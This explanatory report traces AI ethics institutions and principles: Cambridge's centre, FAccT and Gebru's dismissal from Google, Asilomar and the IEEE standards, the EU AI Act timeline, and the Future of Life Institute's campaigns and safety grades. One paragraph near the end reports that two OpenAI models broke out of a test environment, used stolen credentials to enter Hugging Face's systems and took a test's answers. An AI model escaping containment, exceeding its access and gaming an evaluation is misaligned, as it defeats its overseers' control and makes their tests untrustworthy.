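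In a 2020 conference paper, Jess Whittlestone, then at the centre, and Carina Prunkl of Oxford also questioned the division between short-term and long-term work. They argued that people who use these labels combine several separate questions: whether to study existing systems or much more advanced ones, how far ahead to look for effects, and how certain and how extreme those effects must be. Mass surveillance, for example, is a short-term subject because governments can carry it out with existing technology, but it could help a dictatorship stay in power for generations.

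The argument is sound, and it explains how one centre could cover such different subjects, but a director could not use it to decide how to divide a budget of about £1 million a year between them.

### The policy effects Cambridge claims

The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* credits the centre's research with putting AI into the remit of the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body announced in November 2017, and with contributing to a parliamentary committee's report and to American and European strategies. The centre's members also led one of four tracks at a United Nations summit on AI.

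The claim about the government body has the best support, because it comes with a statement from a civil servant. Cora Govett, a deputy director in the responsible department, said that Stephen Cave, then the centre's executive director, "heavily shaped" the body's early programme. Cave had previously been a diplomat, which probably helped. Belfield, himself an associate fellow of the centre, also wrote that the AI community had proposed the body and argued for it.

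Govett's statement is good evidence that the centre influenced what officials worked on, but not that it changed how anyone used AI. The government body could only advise. Ministers had planned to give it a legal basis but never did, and in 2024 they renamed it and made it a unit inside a department. British universities also have a reason to collect such statements, because their influence outside academia affects how much research money the government gives them.

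Rachel Adams is now the centre's executive director, and Cave is its academic director. Adams founded the Global Center on AI Governance and helped lead the drafting of the African Union's AI strategy, according to Globethics' *Rachel Adams*. She has written a book on AI and global inequality, a subject closer to AI Now's interests than to Bostrom's. The centre remains connected to work on long-term risks because it still belongs to the same Cambridge institute as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. If the Leverhulme grant ran for ten years from the opening, it ended in October 2026, and the next funders will probably influence the centre's direction as much as Adams does.

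### Two new conferences

Research institutes need somewhere to publish. In computer science, papers at major conferences count towards jobs and promotions much as journal articles do in other subjects, but papers at small workshops usually count for little. A doctoral student working on algorithmic fairness in 2015 could present at the workshop Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt had started in 2014, but still needed other publications to get a job.

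The workshop's community solved this problem by starting a full conference, which first met at New York University in February 2018. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, adopted it the next year. Now called the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, or FAccT, it publishes work by lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists.

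The first meeting included one of the field's best-known papers, *Gender Shades* by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. The paper tested how well programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Each company's overall accuracy looked respectable because its good results for lighter-skinned men offset these errors. Like ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, the study gave campaigners an easily understood result.

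The AAAI and the ACM started the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in the same month. Price co-chaired the first meeting with Francesca Rossi of IBM, the economist Jason Furman and the lawyer Gary Marchant, so the Cambridge centre was involved from the start. The conference has been more open than FAccT to work on advanced AI, and both Belfield's study of activism and the paper by Prunkl and Whittlestone appeared there in 2020. Marchant told Quartz before the first meeting that self-regulation would be "essential" for AI but also "problematic". He cited nanotechnology, where the chemical company DuPont and an environmental group wrote safety guidelines together before governments acted.

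### Google and Timnit Gebru

Gebru later joined Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team. She had helped found Black in AI, a group for Black researchers. Whittaker told Congress that Gebru had counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees at a leading AI conference in 2016.

In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and five co-authors submitted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to FAccT. The paper criticised large language models, which learn to predict text from collections of writing. It made three main arguments. Training the models takes a great deal of energy, and the people who suffer most from climate change benefit least from the technology. The collections are too large for anyone to check and contain more text from some groups than others. And because the models write fluently, readers may assume that the models understand what they write.

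In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and on what terms, and said that if Google would not tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. She also wrote to a group of colleagues that their work on the company's diversity efforts was pointless. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that parts of her message to colleagues were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

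Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that they had ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. He said that Gebru had demanded to know the identity of everyone who had given feedback, and that Google respected her decision to leave.

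Dean's criticism of the research had some merit. The paper repeated a published estimate that one training experiment had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2021 Google researchers calculated that this was 88 times too high for the company's own equipment. But Google objected to the paper before that correction existed, and reviewers usually ask for changes when a literature review is incomplete. Several of Gebru's colleagues said that internal reviewers normally checked for confidential information rather than missing citations, and often did so at the last minute. FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper.

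Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics", such as analysing faces or sorting people by race, and had told some researchers to "strike a positive tone". The report makes it less likely that the dispute was only about citations.

Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter in support of Gebru. A smaller petition had helped to end Google's ethics council within days in 2019, but Gebru was not reinstated. Chief executive Sundar Pichai apologised that her departure had made some employees question their place at the company. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her emails for evidence of how it had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential documents out of the company. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship and published the paper in March. The paper included a note that some of its seven authors had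 removed their names because their employer required it.

Even by Google's own account, the company decided whether its staff could publish criticism of a technology central to its business. Outsiders could not tell whether it had acted to protect its products or the quality of its research. The same doubt applies to the research that companies do publish, because readers do not know what the companies held back. Blocking even a few papers can discourage criticism, since researchers who have seen a colleague lose her job may choose safer subjects.

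### DAIR

On 2 December 2021, a year after she lost her job, Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and other donors. "Distributed" means its researchers can stay in their own communities rather than move to California. Its first fellow, Raesetje Sefala, used satellite images to study how apartheid segregation still shapes South African towns.

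DAIR and AI Now have similar aims and some of the same funders, and Gebru contributed to *Artificial Power*. Both can publish what they like about a company's products, but they lack the access to models, data and internal plans that Google's Ethical AI team had. In 2024 DAIR and two German research institutions partly got around this with the Data Workers' Inquiry, which paid people who label training data and moderate content to investigate their own workplaces. This gave the researchers evidence that the companies had not agreed to release.

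## Statements of ethical principles, from Asilomar and the IEEE to law

An institute needs staff and years of funding, but almost any organisation can publish a statement of principles, which lists values that AI should respect and usually has no legal force. Companies, governments and professional bodies published dozens of them between 2016 and 2019. One of the best known came from a four-day conference at Asilomar in California. One of the most detailed was the work of IEEE committees of engineers over three years.

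### The vote at Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute held its second large conference from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. More than 100 people came. CSER (2017) described the meeting as a sequel to the Puerto Rico conference, and all three of CSER's founders spoke at Asilomar. The participants in Puerto Rico had agreed in 2015 to recommend more research. This time the organisers wanted to find out whether AI researchers and executives agreed on how people should develop the technology.

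The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were chosen. Before the meeting, the organisers read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, made a long list of opinions on how to manage it, and merged those that overlapped. They then surveyed the people who were coming and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed each principle, added new ones and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. In a final survey, all participants stated whether they supported each version. The institute kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

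The 90% rule gave the list wide support but limited what it could contain. If 100 people voted, eleven opponents were enough to remove a principle. Several signatories had called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2015, but in principle 18 they agreed only that an arms race in such weapons "should be avoided". Under principle 5, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards, but the principle names no standard. The institute's account does not list the proposals that failed, so outsiders cannot tell whether stronger versions were voted down or never proposed.

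The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) include five principles about research, thirteen about ethics and values, and five about longer-term issues such as superintelligence. None mentions discrimination or bias, although ProPublica had published "Machine Bias" eight months earlier.

Signatories could also support the same principle for opposite reasons. Principle 19 is that, without a consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities." Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it as a scientist but told the institute that it bothered him, because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. That implication, he thought, would distract from job losses and from terrorists using AI. Another signatory, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, took the principle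 as a reason to assume that AI would become as capable as possible and to prepare for that.

The web page for the Asilomar principles now shows 5,720 signatures. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a State of California resolution supporting the principles, divides the signatories into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. They include Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who went on to lead competing laboratories. Nobody was responsible for checking whether these three followed principle 5, which recommends cooperating on safety.

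### The engineers' route

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also writes technical standards, including the one behind Wi-Fi. In April 2016 it launched a Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. Havens (2017), in *Ethically Aligned Standards*, wrote that the initiative's task was to give technologists a practical guide. Committees produced a first draft, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), in December 2016. The draft covered more than eighty issues, and Digital Watch's *IEEE publishes a draft guide on ethics and artificial intelligence* reported that anyone could comment until March 2017.

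The public sent the IEEE over 200 pages of comments on its first draft and over 300 pages on the second, which it published in December 2017. More than 1,000 people helped to write, edit or review the "first edition" of 2019. These figures come from the IEEE's summary, which appears in a mailing-list post by Cammozzo (2019), *Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition (EAD1e)*. The IEEE posted the comments on the second draft as it received them, in *EADv2 Feedback*, so readers can compare the objections with the final text, which they cannot do for Asilomar.

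The IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* is much more specific than the Asilomar list. Luccioni and Bengio (2019), in *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence*, single out its proposal that developers treat human well-being as a main measure of success, instead of relying on accuracy or profit. But after three years of work, the document was not binding on engineers, and according to a notice at the front of the first edition, its opinions are the authors' and not necessarily the association's.

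Luccioni and Bengio describe a third route, which gave people outside the field a larger role. Specialists and non-specialists together debated the ten principles of the 2017 Montreal Declaration, and its drafters revised the text in 2018 after public feedback. They also recommended practical steps, such as audits and certificates for AI systems.

The IEEE's initiative also aimed to propose new standards. A standard is more demanding than a guide because a company can claim to meet it and others can check the claim. The IEEE approves a standard if at least 75% of a balloting group return their votes and at least 75% of those voting approve. This threshold is lower than Asilomar's, but the drafters have to respond to each objection, and the text has to be precise enough for an engineer to apply.

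The central standard in the series, IEEE 7000, came out in 2021 and sets out a procedure for design teams. The team identifies everyone a product may affect and asks which values matter to them. It ranks those values, turns them into requirements that engineers can build and test, and keeps records that link each requirement to a value. Suppose a firm is designing a watch that shares an elderly wearer's location with their family. The wearer may value privacy, while the family may value safety. The team might require the watch to send its location only after a fall, which a tester can check. Other standards in the series cover transparency, data privacy and algorithmic bias.

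IEEE 7000 does not specify which values should take priority. A company can follow every step, rank privacy last and still comply, although it will have left a written record of that ranking. The standards are also voluntary unless a customer or a law requires them.

### How many statements there are

Researchers' counts of these statements vary widely. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center picked 36 prominent documents. Green reports that the number published each year in this sample rose from two in 2014 to 16 in 2018. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84. The AI Index (2021), an annual report that grew out of Horvitz's One Hundred Year Study, used a collection of 117 kept by the AI Ethics Lab in Boston. In 2023 Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200.

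| Collection | Documents | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Prominent examples, picked for variety |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Systematic search of web results, lists of links and citations, in five languages |
| AI Ethics Lab | 117 | Running online collection, covering 2015 to 2020 |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Later and broader review, including recommendations on governance |

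The totals differ partly because the later researchers had more years to cover, and partly because nobody has settled what counts as a statement of principles. Jobin and colleagues included DeepMind's five "core principles", the recommendations in AI Now's 2017 report and the Norwegian data protection authority's advice on privacy. A stricter definition would have excluded the last two. The collections also overlap, so their totals cannot be added together. Counts can differ even within a single collection. The AI Index attributes 52 documents to Europe and Central Asia in its main text, but 44 in a note beside it.

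The timing is less doubtful. Most of the documents appeared after 2016, and the AI Index found that publications by technology companies peaked in 2018, the year of the Cambridge Analytica scandal and the staff protests at Google.

Governments soon began to agree on principles too. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted a set drawn up by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation in November 2021. Neither text is legally binding.

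The documents share much of their vocabulary. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 that Jobin and colleagues studied, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Agreement was weaker on enforcement. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 22 guidelines, of which only four dealt with certification for AI products.

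Jobin and colleagues also found that the same words had very different meanings in different documents. Luccioni and Bengio add that two accepted principles can conflict. A developer may need more data and longer training to make a system work equally well for every group, and the extra computing may produce more greenhouse gases. A list containing both "fairness" and "sustainability" does not help the developer decide how much of one to give up for the other.

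### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

By 2019 reviewers had noticed that the lists of AI principles resembled the four principles of medical ethics, which are respect for patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Philosophers call reasoning from such principles "principlism", and it has shaped the training of doctors for decades. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the resemblance did not promise similar success for AI, because principles work in medicine with the help of four things that AI development lacks.

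The first is a common aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to be well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. The maker of a hiring program, the employer who buys it and the applicant it rejects all want different things, and the maker's main legal duty is to its shareholders.

Medicine also has a long professional history, in which doctors rewrote their codes after terrible failures. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, led to new rules on research in the 1970s. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared history to give words like "fair" or "dignity" a settled meaning. Mittelstadt calls these "essentially contested concepts", because people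 can reasonably understand them in conflicting ways. In the COMPAS dispute, for example, Northpointe and ProPublica could both have signed a statement that court algorithms should be fair and still have disagreed about whether COMPAS was.

A third difference is that hospitals already have tested methods for turning principles into decisions. Ethics committees consider hard cases and professional bodies write detailed guidance, so a doctor rarely has to reason directly from "justice". A developer who starts from "fairness" must choose a definition, a way to measure it, and then an acceptable score. Each choice needs its own justification, because people who agree that a system should be fair may still disagree about what score is acceptable.

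Finally, a doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise, and an injured patient can sue. The IEEE and the ACM can expel a member, but the member can still work as a software engineer. Mittelstadt cites an experiment in which software engineers and students read short descriptions of ethical problems. Those told to consider the ACM's code of ethics made much the same decisions as the others. He also cites a combined analysis of many earlier studies, which found that having a code made no detectable difference to unethical behaviour at work, but enforcing one did.

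The evidence is strongest for this last point, although the experiment tested brief exposure to a code, not years of training in one. The argument about shared aims is weaker. Drug companies have shareholders too, and their interests often conflict with those of patients. Mittelstadt answers that strict regulation keeps medical companies from putting profit before patients. That is largely true, but it suggests that medicine depends more on enforceable rules than on a common purpose, and governments can write such rules for AI too.

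Mittelstadt wrote that if AI ethics led to regulation with clear duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes, the approach "could be deemed successful." He also recommended licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, and giving more attention to companies' business models and less to individual engineers' behaviour. Without enforcement, he thought, companies could gain a good reputation just by adopting principles, which critics call ethics washing.

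### Replies in defence of principles

Some defenders accepted the criticism and tried to address it. *P4AI* (2021) keeps the four medical principles and adds a fifth, enforcement. Enforcement here means that researchers should build their obligations to marginalised communities into their work and hold one another to account. It involves no regulator or penalty, so it does not supply what Mittelstadt found missing.

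A better defence is that principles help people reason about conflicts even when they do not settle them. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) points out that principles give developers a common vocabulary, and that principlism comes with six conditions for overriding one principle in favour of another. There must be good reasons for the override, a realistic chance of achieving its aim, and no morally better option. The breach and its bad effects must each be as small as possible, and everyone affected must be treated impartially.

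These conditions can guide real rules. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a developer usually needs to know people's ethnicity, which privacy law protects. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets developers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, share it with nobody else, record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These requirements show how much detail a principle needs before anyone can follow or break it. They also closely match the conditions on alternatives and on keeping the breach small, though the drafters may not have had principlism in mind.

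Practical tools have also multiplied. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) lists ethics assessment tools from AI Now, the city of Dubai's technology office and the EU's expert group, among others. These partly address Mittelstadt's complaint about missing methods, but he asked for *proven* methods, and the list does not show that the tools change what companies build.

*Technology as uncharted territory*, a 2024 paper, reports that many AI ethicists now consider high-level principles insufficient at best. It argues that writing special principles for AI encourages people to treat the technology as new moral ground, an objection that applies to critics and defenders alike. An AI system that reads X-rays is used in a hospital, where strong norms already exist, and one that sorts job applications falls under employment law. But existing norms do not cover everything; employment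 law, for example, did not help decide whether a chatbot must reveal that it is a machine.

### Transparency, from a sentence to a duty

Transparency is the most common principle in these documents and a good test of whether they had any effect. Under Asilomar's principle 7, if an AI system such as the court risk score COMPAS causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. Under principle 8, a system involved in a judicial decision should provide "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority". Principle 8 doesn't specify whether the explanation has to satisfy the judge, the defendant or a statistician, or what happens if it satisfies none of them.

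The IEEE's transparency standard, IEEE 7001, published in 2022, deals with this vagueness by defining separate levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For users, a manual explaining how the system works in general is enough for level 1. At level 3, the user can ask why the system has just done something and get an immediate answer. At level 4, the user can ask what it would do in another situation, so a judge could check how the score would change if the defendant were ten years older. Two inspectors could test a product and agree on its level. But whoever applies the standard chooses the level, so a court may not get level 3 unless it asks for it.

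In April 2019 the European Commission's expert group published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group started from four principles close to the medical ones (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derived seven requirements, including transparency, which it divided into three parts. Traceability means keeping records of the data and methods behind a decision so that someone can find an error later. Explainability means giving reasons in a form suited to the person receiving them. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. The group also wrote a list of questions for companies to ask about their own systems.

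The three routes shared people as well as ideas. The expert group's members included Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, Francesca Rossi, who had signed the Asilomar principles, and Raja Chatila, who chaired the IEEE's initiative. This overlap makes some influence likely, but it does not show that any sentence in the guidelines came from Asilomar.

The link from the guidelines to the law is firmer. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it came into force on 1 August 2024, and its preamble cites the expert group's seven requirements. For a "high-risk" system, a category that includes AI that helps judges to interpret facts and apply the law, all three parts of transparency became duties:

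- The system must automatically record events while it runs.
- Its maker must design it so that users can interpret its output, and must supply instructions describing its accuracy and known risks.
- A person whom a decision seriously affects can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

Besides the principles, these duties had a source in the EU's data protection law, passed in April 2016, which already gave people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. Lawmakers might have extended that right to more AI systems without Asilomar or the IEEE. The expert group probably influenced the list of duties more than the decision to legislate.

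### What applies in December 2026

The duties closest to the Asilomar principles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them. The European Union said this was mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. Those standards come from Europe's own standards bodies, so IEEE 7001 cannot simply take their place.

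| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Since 2 February 2025 | Bans on some uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour |
| Since 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| Since 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people about chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation; marking of AI-generated content by new systems |
| Since 2 December 2026 | Marking by systems already on sale before August; ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
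| From 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as courts, policing and hiring |
| From 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts |

The transparency rules in force today therefore mostly require disclosure. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* notes that the Act's Article 50, which covers chatbots, synthetic content and deepfakes, went ahead largely unchanged while companies were watching the high-risk rules. A company must tell people that they are talking to a machine unless this is obvious. The maker of an image generator must mark its output in a way that software can detect, and whoever publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. The amendment gave makers of older generators four extra months for marking, which ended on 2 December. The other disclosure duties had no extension, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by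 the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Companies that break Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. The same limit applies to makers of general-purpose models. Massa, Grech and Scicluna write that the Commission can enforce those makers' duties from August 2026. To help companies comply, the Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, and there is a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

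Principle 8 was about explaining to a defendant why a machine gave a high score, which labels on machine-made pictures do not do. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to be of much use before December 2027. A high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design, but if it is meant for public authorities, the maker and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030. A European court that buys a risk-scoring system next year could use it for more than two years before the transparency duties apply to that system.

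## The Future of Life Institute after 2017

### From volunteers to a paid staff

For a few years after Asilomar, the Future of Life Institute mostly continued to bring researchers together and give them grants, as it had since 2015. Its second grants competition, in 2018, was limited to the safety of artificial general intelligence and awarded about $2 million to ten projects. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a summary of the institute's American tax filings, lists spending of $3.0 million in 2018 and under $0.5 million in 2020. The filings list no salaries before 2021.

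In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute a large amount of cryptocurrency with no conditions attached. ProPublica lists contributions of $670.5 million for that year. The institute never had $665.8 million to spend, though some people quote that figure as its endowment in 2021. It recorded a loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets and ended 2021 with $537.2 million.

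A year later the filings show assets of only $11.8 million, after expenses of $379 million. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) puts spending on its activities in 2022 at $4.4 million. The most likely explanation is that the institute moved most of the money to a separate legal entity. According to the institute's *Finances*, it spent $46.2 million in 2025, did little fundraising and still covered the difference from endowment funds. The organisation in the tax filings had only $6.3 million at the end of 2024, so the endowment must be somewhere else.

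In 2021 the Future of Life Institute began to change from a "largely volunteer-run organization with a bare handful of staff" into an international one, according to its annual report. The report lists 19 staff for 2022, and the institute later reported more than 35. Grants made up $26.7 million, or 58%, of its spending in 2025. Media and outreach cost $5.8 million, compared with roughly $0.7 million in 2022. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation in the United States.

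The institute takes no money from governments, large technology companies or anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence. That now excludes Elon Musk, its first big donor. The institute says Buterin has no role in its decisions. It can therefore criticise any company without losing income, which the Partnership on AI cannot do. But few outsiders can restrain it, and the five directors in its 2024 filing were still its five founders.

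### General-purpose AI in the European law

The institute began working on AI policy in 2017, and its most important claim is that it influenced the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal set duties according to what a system was for, such as hiring or policing. A model like OpenAI's GPT-3, which could draft a poem or sort job applications, had no single purpose, so its maker might have escaped most of the duties.

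In August 2021 the institute sent the Commission recommendations on such models. Slovenia, which then chaired the negotiations between national governments, instead proposed to exclude them from the law. The institute kept lobbying, and in May 2022 France, the next chair, proposed requirements for their developers. The European Parliament included requirements in the version it passed in June 2023, and the final law kept similar ones.

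The institute calls its role "instrumental". The timing gives the claim some support, since France changed the text six months before ChatGPT came out, so public alarm about chatbots cannot explain the change. But this is the institute's own account, and the institute had allies. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute and researchers including Timnit Gebru also called for the law to cover general-purpose AI. If the institute did tip the decision, it spent little to do so, as advocacy in Europe took 10% of its 2022 budget, or about $440,000.

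### The six-month pause

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published its best-known letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. The letter also called for a regulator for AI, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI-generated content and liability for harm caused by AI.

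Staff had written the letter with advice from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The total later passed 30,000. Some early names were false because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to check them. Some signatories had reservations, including Mostaque, who doubted that a six-month pause was the best idea.

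No company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman said at an MIT event in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed it was. Musk founded xAI the same year. The institute's staff had guessed in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the laboratories "themselves would like a pause" but felt pressure from competitors to continue. If so, a public appeal could not help much, because it gave no company any assurance that the others would stop too.

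### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The first work the letter cited as evidence of "profound risks" was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper behind Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru, Bender and their two listed co-authors (2023) objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They traced the letter to longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among the most important moral tasks, and called that view a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI does now.

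Gebru and colleagues named three such harms: companies exploit workers and take people's data, synthetic media spreads oppressive ideas and makes information less reliable, and power becomes concentrated among a few people. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", because people who believe a program has a mind may trust it too much and may blame it for what its makers did. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected, such as migrants, gig workers and content moderators, to have a say.

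Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The institute answered the group's statement the same day. It called discrimination, misinformation, lost jobs and concentrated economic power "deeply concerning" and said it had backed measures against them, including the AI Act. It added that nobody had to choose between the two sets of problems. It responded to Mitchell's question by suggesting that a model's power be measured by the computation used to train it, so that a pause could cover every training run above a set threshold.

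Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the present harms, since watermarks and liability would help with some of them. Their criticism of its emphasis was better founded, because the letter opens with the danger of uncontrollable minds and does not mention workers' conditions or discrimination. This matters if attention is scarce. If legislators will pass only one AI law in a decade, a campaign about extinction can displace one about hiring software. That did not happen in Europe, because the AI Act covers both.

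Some of what Gebru and colleagues called hypothetical has since happened. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. The models used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and took the answers to a test they were being given. The incident is evidence against the group's claim that loss of control was imaginary, but it is consistent with their other point, that the company that built the system is responsible.

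The institute later took up more immediate harms as well. In October 2023 it published a letter with the youth group Encode Justice on current and future dangers. The institute says that in 2024 it worked with Encode and the National Organization for Women on a campaign to make everyone involved in producing a harmful deepfake liable for it.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, a much stronger demand than a pause. Under its new statement, the prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. The prohibition had no end date, so the burden of proof would fall on the developers.

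The institute's statement on superintelligence drew over 50,000 early signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that had organised a statement on extinction risk in 2023. The Center called them the broadest group ever to sign a letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, Steve Bannon from the American right and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama. The institute's website now shows 134,015 signatures. A poll released with the superintelligence statement found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable.

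The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign, although a few employees did, including Leo Gao of OpenAI. The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or decide that scientists had reached a consensus. These gaps probably helped it attract signatures from both left and right, since Bannon and Rice would be unlikely to agree on a regulator.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

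The Future of Life Institute has also published grades for AI companies since late 2024. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. They sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

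Seven outside experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades. The graders were Stuart Russell, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Robert Trager of Oxford, Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode. The summary scorecard from the Future of Life Institute gives these results, where an A is worth 4.0 points and a C 2.0:

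| Company | Score | Overall grade | Winter 2025 | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D- | F |
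| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F |

Four companies did worse than in the previous edition and only Meta did better. The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

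The method has several weaknesses. Each grader decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the panel broadly agreed or split. Small differences can also change a grade. Suppose that all seven experts graded all six domains and that every grade counted equally. If one expert had raised OpenAI by one full letter in one domain, its score would have risen by

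1 ÷ (7 × 6) ≈ 0.024,

from 2.28 to just over 2.30, which is the threshold for a C+. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C therefore means little, whereas the gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to explain in this way.

The index is better at measuring what companies publish and promise than what their products do. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and detailed written policies give the graders more to reward. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns readers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The panel ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment a few weeks before the company disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

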